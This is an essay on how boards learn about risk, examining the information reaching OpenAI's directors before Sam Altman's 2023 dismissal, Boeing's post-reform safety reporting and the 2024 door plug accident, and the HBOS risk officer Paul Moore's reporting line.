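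Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. In February 2024 OpenAI said that putting it in his name had been the quickest way to get started, that the arrangement had always been temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. He gave up ownership in April. The essay on Toner's interview reports finding no occasion on which he had publicly claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. He had told a Senate hearing that he had no equity in the company, which is a narrower claim. Toner may have meant things he said to the board in private.

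OpenAI's explanation covers why Altman owned the fund, but not why the directors did not know about it. Directors need to know what a chief executive owns to judge whether he has a conflict of interest, and even a temporary arrangement would have taken only a sentence to disclose.

### What directors heard about safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint committee called the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. Unlike Boeing's directors, who had no link to the company's internal safety panel, OpenAI's directors heard about the committee's decisions, but at least once they heard from Altman.

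Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She gave no details at the time. Altman replied the next day that he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events, also without giving details.

Hagey gives a more specific account, in which Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the company's next major model. Toner later found out that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* includes Altman's answer about the Startup Fund but none about the three enhancements. He might have misremembered or passed on someone else's mistake. The committee's records should show which enhancements it had approved and when, so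 this claim is easier to check than most of the others.

If the claim is correct, the directors were worse off than if they had heard nothing. A director who hears nothing about a new feature may still ask whether anyone has reviewed it, but has no reason to ask after hearing that the committee approved it.

The same account says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman did not tell the board. Summaries of Hagey's reporting differ on Altman's role. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports only that he failed to tell the directors, which leaves open the possibility that he learned of the test afterwards. The commentator thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, writes in a longer summary in *OpenAI #12* that Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the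 test among the events that led the board to act.

The episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, differs because Altman allegedly misled an executive. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the committee's review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Murati then asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who, in Hagey's account, denied having said so.

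At the trial, Musk's lawyer suggested to Schizer that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. But Tokenfeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that Murati made sure the model went to the committee. If so, the review process worked because an executive checked what Altman had told her. Directors who heard only that the committee had reviewed the model would not have known that it had nearly skipped review.

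Even with accurate reports about the committee, the directors might still not have known whether the features it approved were safe. Toner testified that making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry because there is no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe (Lopatto, 2026). She described the committee's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### A claim the directors could check themselves

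In October 2023, Toner published a paper that included some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever recalled that it praised Anthropic, a competitor. He testified that he had thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board.

According to Toner, Altman then lied to other directors to push her out. The *New York Times* reported that he had told them McCauley wanted Toner to go, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". In Hagey's account, the director he told was Sutskever. The *Wall Street Journal* had earlier reported, in milder terms, that Altman had "left a misleading perception" about what another director thought. Altman's general denial in 2024 also covered this claim.

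The directors were better able to judge this claim than the other claims because they could check it without asking anyone at the company. One director knew what Altman had said and another knew what she had really thought, so they only had to talk to each other. They could still have misunderstood him. Saying that a colleague has doubts about Toner may give the impression that the colleague wants her removed.

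It also hurt Altman's credibility more than its subject would suggest. The independent directors could not easily verify what the Deployment Safety Board had approved, so they had to decide how far to trust him. If they believed he had misrepresented one director to another, they had good reason to doubt what he told them about matters they could not check.

### A tester's conversation with a director

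Altman was only one reason that directors knew little about OpenAI's technology. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, tested GPT-4 in 2022 as part of the company's red team, a group of testers who look for dangerous behaviour before a release. He told the story five days after the dismissal in an episode and essay titled *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and 80,000 Hours also published it later.

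The version of GPT-4 that Labenz first tested would help with anything from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI later gave him a "Safety" version, which he found almost the same. He asked friends who worked on AI safety what to do, and they advised him to speak to a board member before going any further.

The director Labenz spoke to knew little about GPT-4. They had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was powerful, but had not used it. They were confident they could get access if they wanted. Labenz, an outsider, had been using it for more than two months.

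Labenz describes one conversation with a director he did not name, and his account does not cover the rest of the board, which included the company's chief scientist, Sutskever. Still, the director did not complain of being refused access. A warning had reached them without passing through management, but a director who has never used a product can hardly judge a warning about it without asking management for an opinion. Labenz answers the question in his title by saying he doesn't think so.

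### Sutskever's memo

In 2023 the independent directors began to get information from executives without going through Altman. Toner testified that this began when Sutskever approached her with his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Murati also told board members of her doubts about Altman's leadership.

Murati may have taken a risk in doing so. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's account, after Murati complained about Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that is accurate, Altman discouraged another executive from reporting to the board, in addition to leaving things out of his own reports.

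The directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who wanted to know if he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to the three independent directors in a disappearing email. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

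He said he used a disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. He said he did not send it to Altman because, if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. He also had a personal grievance, because Altman had promised both him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research. He wrote the memo to persuade the directors, and they needed to read it with that in mind, though none of this makes it false.

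The lawyers went through parts of the memo with him at the deposition:

| Subject | Where Sutskever got it | Whom he had not asked |
|---|---|---|
| How Altman had left Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups | Murati, who was repeating what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her | Lightcap |
| How Brockman had left an earlier job | Murati | Brockman |
| What Kwon had said about reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's screenshots | Kwon |
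| Retaliation against Murati for her feedback | At least partly Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who had been at the meetings |
| Conflicting promises about who would run research | His own dealings with Altman | – |

Sutskever recalled that most or all of the screenshots in the memo had come from Murati. When the lawyers asked why he had not spoken to the other people involved, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed what Murati told him. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee's review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo suggested that the directors speak to other employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not know whether the directors had done so.

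How much a 52-page memo proves depends on how many independent sources it has. Suppose directors think there is a 50% chance that an executive habitually misleads people, and that a colleague is three times as likely to accuse him if he does than if he doesn't. If three colleagues accuse him independently, the odds that he misleads people rise to 27 to 1, or 96%. If two of the three only repeat what the first told them, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

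The board's evidence was somewhere between these two cases. Much of the memo depended on Murati, but Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of the dispute over research. The directors also knew for themselves about the ChatGPT launch and what Altman had said about McCauley, and Toner had found out about the GPT-4 enhancements. Murati later repeated some of her account under oath, testifying that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and had at times been deceptive.

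When asked, Sutskever said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He now considered second-hand knowledge a reason to investigate further. He called the board's process "rushed" and blamed its inexperience.

### A pattern or a series of misunderstandings

Toner testified that the cause of Altman's dismissal was "a pattern of behavior" concerning both his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. In her 2024 interview she said that he could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any individual case, but that after years of this the four directors who dismissed him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

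The essay on her interview takes the claims one at a time, and anyone who does the same will probably find each inconclusive. ChatGPT was a minor release until the public took it up, and the fund was in Altman's name for convenience. But the directors had to decide whether they could rely on him in future, so it was reasonable to consider the incidents together, since six doubtful omissions are more worrying than one.

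But looking for a pattern can mislead a board, because directors who distrust an executive are likely to see later omissions as deliberate, and few people record the occasions when he told them what they needed to know. Altman's email of October 2022 would be one of those occasions. A fair test would have been to put the incidents to him and check his explanations against documents and other witnesses, which the board did not do.

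### A decision the board could not explain

On 16 November the four directors voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president. Their public statement the next day gave no examples of what Altman had failed to tell them.

According to thezvi's summary, the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, because most of their information had come from her. They were also counting on her support, but did not tell even her why they had dismissed Altman. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, but did not definitely remember doing so. If he had, she knew what he had told the directors, but not which of his claims had persuaded them.

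Murati had complained about Altman, but she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". At one meeting, she and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the entire staff if OpenAI collapsed, so employees could threaten to leave without much risk. Nearly all of them, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter saying they would quit unless Altman returned.

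Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He later testified that he had signed the letter to try to save the company. He also recalled a meeting at which the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner answered that it would be consistent. That position might be defensible for a non-profit whose purpose is safety, but it was unlikely to reassure employees.

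Toner has argued that employees backed Altman over the board because the only alternative anyone offered them was the destruction of the company, Silicon UK reports. The letter is therefore poor evidence about whether he had been candid. Most signatories had never attended a board meeting and had not seen the memo.

The board's difficulty came partly from how it had got its information. Directors who bypass a chief executive have to rely on people who work for him, and those people will often speak only in confidence. Confidentiality protects them, but it also keeps the directors from checking their accounts with other witnesses and from later telling anyone what they know. OpenAI's directors could safely have mentioned the Startup Fund and the launch of ChatGPT, since neither example depended on information from Murati. But these were the incidents Altman could most readily explain, and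 they might not have persuaded many employees.

Before the vote, a law firm working for the independent directors could have interviewed Kwon and Lightcap and asked for the Deployment Safety Board's records. This investigation would have given the directors evidence from several sources and made the complaints harder to trace to Murati, but it would have taken time, and Altman might have found out. Sutskever's fear that Altman would make the discussions disappear explains why the directors hurried, but no one can know whether Altman would have succeeded.

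### What WilmerHale found

When Altman came back, Toner and McCauley left the board and Sutskever lost his seat, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor joined as chair and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers as a member. The new board promised that an independent committee, made up of Taylor and Summers, would review the events. On 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

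OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. It concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had believed dismissing him would ease management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company.

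WilmerHale also criticised the board for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. This fits Sutskever's testimony that he had not checked his claims and that the process was rushed.

Taylor told reporters that the board had acted in good faith and that the matter was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). He said the new board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. Altman rejoined the board, which also added three directors and created an anonymous hotline for staff. When Toner gave her interview two months later, Taylor said the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues".

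Both sides can find support in the summary. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This confirms that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he had not been candid, but it does not establish that they were right. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not "mandate" removal, which leaves open whether it would have justified removal. The summary names no incident and does not state whether Altman misled anyone.

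The finding about safety can be reconciled with Toner's account, although the two seem to contradict each other. Toner claimed that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes. That is a complaint about his honesty, not a claim that the board dismissed him because a product was dangerous. The boundary between honesty and safety is not entirely clear, though, because at the trial Sutskever connected his doubts about Altman's behaviour to the safe development of AI.

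Toner and McCauley complained in *The Economist* that OpenAI had given few specifics and had not released the report to employees, the press or the public. Companies often keep internal investigations private, and Toner's own board had explained itself even less. There are reasons to trust the review. Taylor and Summers had joined the board after the dismissal, at the request of the outgoing directors, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. But they were reviewing a decision the company had already reversed, and a finding against Altman could have revived the November crisis. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell what the investigators concluded about the GPT-4 enhancements or any other claim.

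### Altman's testimony and the 2026 verdict

Altman told the jury on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He said he was honest and trustworthy, criticised how the board had handled his removal, and called the events "an incredible betrayal".

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. Molo then asked about the testimony of Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman disputed Molo's description of the testimony and asked to see the words. He acknowledged that trust between him and the directors had broken down and that they had disagreed strongly.

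Altman's answer was mostly about his intent, but the directors' problem did not depend entirely on that. If he told them in good faith that the committee had approved three enhancements when it had approved one, they were as badly informed as if he had lied. His intent does matter for how they should have responded. A board can correct honest mistakes by asking for the committee's decisions in writing, but a chief executive who wants to deceive it may find other ways.

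Musk had sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, arguing that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. On 18 May, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had filed too late, so they never had to decide whom to believe. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they did not rule on the merits of his complaint. They also did not reach the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

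The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). Even if he had sued in time, the jurors could have decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose without deciding whether Altman had misled his directors. Musk said he would appeal.

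## Boeing after its reforms, and the door plug accident of 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Workers at Boeing's factory had left out the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. By then the company's directors had spent more than four years building the safety reporting they had lacked before the crashes of 2018 and 2019. The accident shows how much a board can miss even when it receives safety reports at every meeting.

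The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, interviewed factory workers and managers and examined production records. The main source on what the directors received is a stockholder suit that the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed in August 2026. The court had the board's papers, but no director testified.

### What directors now received

Most of the reforms date from 2019 to 2021, according to a timeline in FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which Congress ordered after the crashes. The board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee and separated the posts of chairman and chief executive. All of Boeing's engineers now reported up to the chief engineer. The head of a new safety organisation reported to the chief engineer and to the committee. Boeing also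 launched Speak Up, an online portal where employees could confidentially report concerns about safety, quality or ethics. In settling the first stockholder suit, Boeing promised to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety.

The board met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety every time, as Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, recounts. Directors received several kinds of report:

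| Report | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial aircraft update | Full board, at every meeting | Safety and quality risks, alongside production targets |
| Global safety update | Full board, twice a year | Safety initiatives |
| Risk register | Safety committee | Measurements of particular hazards, and attempts to reduce them |
| In-service safety report | Safety committee | Recent incidents and their likely causes |
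| Special attention report | Safety committee | Selected problems, such as the amount of repair work |
| Safety management report | Safety committee | Progress of the new safety system, including Speak Up |
| Compliance risk report | Audit committee, once a year | The main legal risks |

The safety committee, whose members were all independent directors, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The order of the court exhibits suggests that about 15 of those meetings came before the accident, roughly one every seven weeks. Boeing also aimed to tell directors about serious incidents within 24 hours of learning about them, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

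### Five rivets and four bolts

The panel that blew out was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier that built about 70% of each 737 MAX, had delivered the fuselage to Boeing's Renton factory with five faulty rivets beside the plug. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs what happened next.

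On 1 September 2023 Boeing asked Spirit's staff at the factory to fix the rivets. Five days later a contract mechanic recorded that he had replaced them, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. The companies disagreed for several days over whether the rivets were acceptable, and by 17 September Boeing staff had escalated the delay to the third tier of factory management. That evening someone wrote in the tracking system that workers could not remove anything until a removal record had been written.

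A removal record lists the parts workers have taken off and the steps for putting them back. It also requires an inspector to check the result. Workers had to take out four bolts to open the plug, so they needed such a record, but nobody created one.

The plug was open by the morning of 18 September. The door team's most experienced member, who usually opened plugs, was on leave that day and the next. He believed he was the only person on the team proficient with every type of 737 door, and he had shown one or perhaps two colleagues how to open a plug. Investigators interviewed four other team members, and none had ever opened one.

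Spirit's mechanics replaced the rivets on 19 September. Someone closed the plug that evening, when no member of the door team was on duty. A photograph that Boeing employees texted each other at about 18:39, while discussing how to refit the cabin interior, shows the closed plug with no bolts in the three visible locations. By the next day, wall panels covered the plug, and a quality inspector signed off the job after checking that the rivet paperwork was complete, without looking at the aircraft. The NTSB could not establish who had opened or closed the plug.

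The aircraft made about 150 flights while the plug crept upward by fractions of an inch. It came free at 14,830 feet, and seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. According to a later engineering review by Boeing, just one of the two lower bolts would have held the plug.

### What the reports contained

Directors had heard about most of the conditions that led to the accident, but only in general terms.

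| What happened in September 2023 | What directors heard before the accident | Detail absent from the court's account |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit's rivets needed repair | Spirit's fuselages had defects, and Boeing was setting up about twelve repair stations | Some repairs required workers to open a door plug |
| Nobody wrote a removal record | The FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and formal notices | What the notices were about |
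| Nobody experienced with plugs was on duty | The workforce was "new and inexperienced" | How few people could do particular uncommon jobs |
| An inspector signed off the job from paperwork | Workers were wrongly certifying steps as complete | Some final checks did not involve looking at the aircraft |

The information gap was widest on removal records. Boeing's instructions for removing parts had caused documented compliance problems for at least ten years. In June 2023, three months before the rivet repair, the company opened a formal risk review called "Removals", partly because its data showed that the problems kept recurring. The review was still open when the plug blew out. Zurn's opinion does not mention any report to the directors about the review.

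Boeing had therefore identified the process that was about to fail, but apparently only management knew. This does not look like concealment, since the review was unfinished and was one of many at a company with more than 150,000 employees. A manager preparing a board paper could easily have left the review out as too detailed, even though it concerned whether Boeing could prove that its aircraft were properly assembled.

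The reports on staffing were accurate but of little use to directors. Most large manufacturers lost experienced workers during the pandemic, and a director who read about the difficult job market would have been as likely to think of delays as of defects such as missing bolts. The head of the 737 programme told investigators that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% a decade earlier to 25 or 30%. Boeing's senior vice president of quality knew of no assessment of how this change affected safety, so management may have had none to give the board.

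### Whether more reporting would have helped

No board report could have revealed the missing bolts, because nobody had recorded their removal. After the accident, Boeing searched its production system and found 62 occasions since 2018 on which workers had opened or removed a door plug, all with proper removal records. But the search could find only recorded openings, so it would have missed the one that led to the accident. A monthly chart of removal records for the directors would have had the same flaw.

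The weakness in the process for removing parts was easier to find. A director who read that the FAA had sent formal notices could have asked which rules they concerned. Boeing later acknowledged, in a plea agreement negotiated with the Department of Justice, that the FAA had taken numerous formal or informal actions since 2019 over its policy on removals. A director who asked would probably have heard about the problem, and could then have proposed that inspectors compare a sample of finished aircraft with their records, which can reveal unrecorded work that another report would miss.

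Even so, the question might not have prevented the accident. Boeing had tried for years to correct the removals process, and the FAA had accepted its attempts, which the NTSB later found ineffective. The NTSB named Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause, and said that ineffective supervision by the FAA had contributed. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported. A director would have needed to doubt both management and the regulator to insist on more.

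The new arrangements worked much better once everyone knew there was a problem. The safety committee met within a day of the accident and again on 10 and 12 January, and some of its members inspected the Renton factory on 18 January. By contrast, the first communication to directors that appears in the court documents after the Lion Air crash in 2018 is a half-page email sent seven days after the crash.

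### Speak Up and the expert panel

The panel that Congress had ordered published its review in February 2024, seven weeks after the accident. It had spent a year studying how Boeing managed safety, and did not investigate the accident itself. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven staff surveys, and held over 250 interviews with employees of Boeing and the FAA.

The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Many employees did not know which reporting system to use, and some doubted that Speak Up was anonymous. Employees preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter these concerns into the company's safety system. Managers who controlled pay and promotion could end up investigating complaints from their own part of the company, and the panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report.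 Employees who did report were not always told the outcome.

These findings affect how a director should read figures from the Speak Up portal. On 7 December 2023, four weeks before the accident, management told the safety committee that employees had filed fewer reports than in 2022. Suppose employees have 1,000 concerns one year and report 300 of them (30%) through the portal. The next year they have 1,100 concerns but report only 275 (25%). Reports fall by 8% even though concerns rise by 10%. To tell this apart from a real improvement, directors would have needed to know how much employees trusted the portal.

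Before the accident, experienced production workers used Speak Up to report that newer colleagues needed more training, and Boeing began reviewing its training partly in response. It is unclear whether directors heard about those reports.

The panel relied mainly on interviews, which limits its evidence. It spoke to only one director, and some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. But it also examined how the board rewarded executives, which does not depend on anyone's recollection. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022, so the bonus formula gave them little incentive to press a safety concern that might delay deliveries.

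The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The recommendations in the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* include a new independent review of safety culture in Boeing's commercial aircraft division.

### When a report becomes a red flag

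Three public pension funds, two from Ohio and one from Oklahoma, sued 25 current and former directors and officers. They argued that the board's system for monitoring safety had produced "dozens" of red flags and that the directors had ignored them. They could not argue, as stockholders had after the crashes, that the board had no such system. Ninety-five pages of their complaint described reports to the board.

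The case went to Morgan Zurn, who had written the 2021 opinion against Boeing's earlier directors. She had since joined the Delaware Supreme Court but returned to the lower court to decide the case. On 13 August 2026 she dismissed all the claims.

The funds were suing on Boeing's behalf, so they would normally have had to ask the board to bring the case itself. To avoid this, they had to show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially, because they faced a substantial likelihood of liability. That in turn required specific facts suggesting bad faith. Under the test Zurn applied, a report is a red flag only if:

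1. it actually reached the directors;
2. it signalled a violation of law or a coming corporate disaster so clearly that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty; and
3. the misconduct it pointed to was similar enough to what later caused the harm.

Zurn found the reports insufficient for different reasons. She treated staff shortages, repairs and delays as business risks, which directors may weigh as they think best, rather than signs of illegality. The FAA's notices about removal records might have been a red flag, but the funds had not alleged that directors knew what the notices concerned. The directors had received reports of debris left in aircraft and poor control of tools, but the funds had not connected either problem to the door plug. She called the rest "yellow flags".

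The funds also alleged that the board had knowingly approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Zurn found no allegation that the targets themselves broke the law. The board papers showed that management postponed production increases when defects or regulators required it.

She was concerned that accepting the main claim would penalise boards for doing what the Caremark duty requires. Directors who asked for detailed reports would give future plaintiffs a list of things they had failed to fix, and would leave more evidence than directors who asked for little. She therefore declined to turn the volume of Boeing's reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She is right that a large number of warnings proves little by itself, because any honest account of building aircraft will contain hundreds of problems, and some of them will look like predictions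 after an accident.

### The pension funds' case

The funds' strongest argument concerned "stamping", which certifies that a manufacturing step is complete. A false stamp can break the law, and for two years the audit committee received reports that listed stamping as part of a high-priority risk. According to the 2023 report, the rate of violations had stayed steady since 2021 and Boeing's efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Directors therefore knew about a specific compliance problem and that management had not solved it.

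Zurn answered that the same reports described extensive work on the problem, including new training and an analysis of its causes. She saw this as a continuing risk that management was addressing, not one that required the board to step in. Delaware courts have long held that a failed attempt to fix something is not bad faith. But she did not say how many years of failed attempts would require the board to act. Executives can nearly always present a plan along with a problem, so a report that includes a plan may never count as a red flag unless the directors check whether the plan is working.

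Stamping was also more closely connected to the accident than debris or missing tools were. The mechanic who claimed to have replaced the rivets had stamped the work falsely. Five days earlier, Boeing workers had misused a "short stamp", which records work that must wait until later. The NTSB found that using it correctly might have given someone a chance to notice the missing bolts. However, neither misuse of a stamp caused workers to leave the bolts out.

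Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) describes a broader theory behind the case, that a company that promises reform and then fails again should face stricter liability. Zurn applied the usual standard. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a law firm's memorandum to clients, notes that the crashes involved software design whereas the door plug involved manufacturing. The causes did differ, but the earlier warnings had not been only about software. Ed Pierson warned in 2018 that exhausted workers at Renton were bypassing procedures. His warning had been public for years when workers in the same factory opened the door plug without a removal record.

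Zurn wrote that the funds' own complaint described "a board that was attentive to safety", but she had to decide only whether the funds had alleged bad faith, so her ruling does not establish that the board oversaw safety well. In a separate federal case, investors accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety. An appeals court ruled in July 2026 that they could not proceed as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

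AirlineGeeks' *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over 737 MAX Door Plug Blowout* reported that it was not yet clear whether the pension funds could appeal Zurn's decision. No news of an appeal seems to have followed.

### What boards will ask for and write down

Directors can now ask for candid and detailed reports with less fear that stockholders will use them in court, and managers benefit too. Whoever wrote in 2023 that the stamping programme had not produced meaningful improvement helped the directors, and the court did not treat that candour as evidence against anyone. If it had, company lawyers would have had good reason to soften the next report.

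The ruling's legal test also gives a cautious director some reason not to ask for details about regulatory notices. A director who reads that the FAA has sent some notices has learned of a general risk. If she asks what they concern and hears that Boeing keeps breaking a particular rule, she may have a red flag and a duty to act. The Caremark duty should discourage directors from avoiding such questions, because it also covers those who consciously fail to monitor, but a stockholder would struggle to prove from the minutes that a director had deliberately avoided one.

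Delaware's 2025 amendments to its law on inspecting company records make the wording of minutes and board papers more important. They generally limit stockholders to formal records, such as minutes and the materials given to directors, and make emails much harder to obtain. Boards have a reason to keep proper minutes, because a court can order a company without them to produce substitutes. Debevoise advises companies to record the diagnosis of each risk, who is responsible for it and what they are doing about it, as Boeing had done.

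Following this sensible advice may well help a board oversee risk better. But formal papers mainly show what reached the directors, and seldom what executives knew and left out. After the crashes, stockholders obtained executives' emails as well as minutes, which is partly why outsiders can compare what Boeing's managers knew in 2018 with what they told the board. Under the new rules, stockholders will find it much harder to make that comparison before they sue. In the door plug case, the "Removals" review came to light through an investigation by the NTSB, which had the power to question Boeing's managers about what they had known.

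## Direct reporting lines and private sessions for risk and safety staff

A direct reporting line lets a risk or safety officer report to the board or one of its committees without going through the chief executive. Paul Moore proposed one for his own post at HBOS, the British bank formed when Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001. He says his boss strongly reprimanded him for the suggestion. Moore lost his job at the end of 2004, and HBOS failed in October 2008.

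As head of group regulatory risk, Moore checked whether the bank was complying with the rules of its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). He reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis, but also spoke at meetings of the board and its audit committee. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FCA and PRA, the regulators that replaced the FSA, examined his case. Moore, who had sued the bank, gave his side of the story in a memorandum to Parliament's Treasury Committee in February 2009. The memorandum quotes emails from the time, and *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009) reprints it in full.

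### What Moore told the directors

In 2004 Moore's team reviewed whether the sales culture at HBOS had got out of control, and concluded that it had. He says he told the board to consider how much sales growth the bank could achieve "without putting customers and colleagues at risk", and that the company secretary left this out of the minutes. When Moore complained, Ellis replied by email that HBOS did not keep verbatim minutes and that he thought this one was "OK". Moore took this as a warning not to ask for a correction, but the email is milder than that, and in it Ellis suggested that Moore take any concerns to the company secretary.

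Moore also says that he submitted the full version of a critical report on Halifax, but someone left it out of the audit committee's papers. When he circulated it late, Ellis objected that the directors had already seen the appendices or could have done so. Ellis wrote that sending them separately looked as if "we're making an issue of it when we're not". According to Moore, the committee's chair, Tony Hobson, thanked him and said he now understood how serious the issues were. If Moore and Ellis were both right, the directors had access to the details but did not grasp their importance until Moore circulated the full report.

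Moore therefore had far better access to directors than Boeing's engineers had before the 737 MAX crashes. But the chief executive, James Crosby, still decided whether Moore kept his job. Moore told the FSA that he learned of his redundancy on 8 November 2004, and he quotes Crosby as writing that "the decision was mine and mine alone".

Crosby gave a parliamentary commission a different explanation in 2012, which is reproduced in Fraser's *HBOS whistleblower hits back at James Crosby's claims*. He said HBOS had decided to give risk a higher profile by creating the post of group risk director, and had chosen someone better qualified to fill it, which left no suitable role for Moore. Crosby denied that the bank had "in any way removed Paul because he was a source of challenge". Moore answered that the regulator required his job, so it could not have become redundant. But the regulator required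 only that somebody oversee compliance, and HBOS gave that responsibility to the new group risk director, Jo Dawson.

Acting on Moore's warning might not have saved the bank. It failed mainly because of its corporate lending, overseas expansion and dependence on money borrowed from financial markets, while Moore was mainly concerned with sales to ordinary customers. In December 2004 he told the FSA that he had good relations with every division except retail.

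### The KPMG inquiry

Moore took his allegations to the FSA, which delayed approving Dawson's appointment and consulted HBOS about an outside inquiry. HBOS's audit committee appointed KPMG, the bank's own auditor, where Moore had once been a partner. The FSA had also considered PwC, but PwC had just reviewed HBOS's risk function. The FCA and PRA found no record that supervisors had considered a third firm.

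KPMG interviewed 28 people for about 80 hours and reported in April 2005. It found no evidence that HBOS had made Moore redundant for doing his job too well, and named his poor relationships with important colleagues as a key factor. It also found his department's reporting lines appropriate and nothing to suggest that Dawson was unfit for her post.

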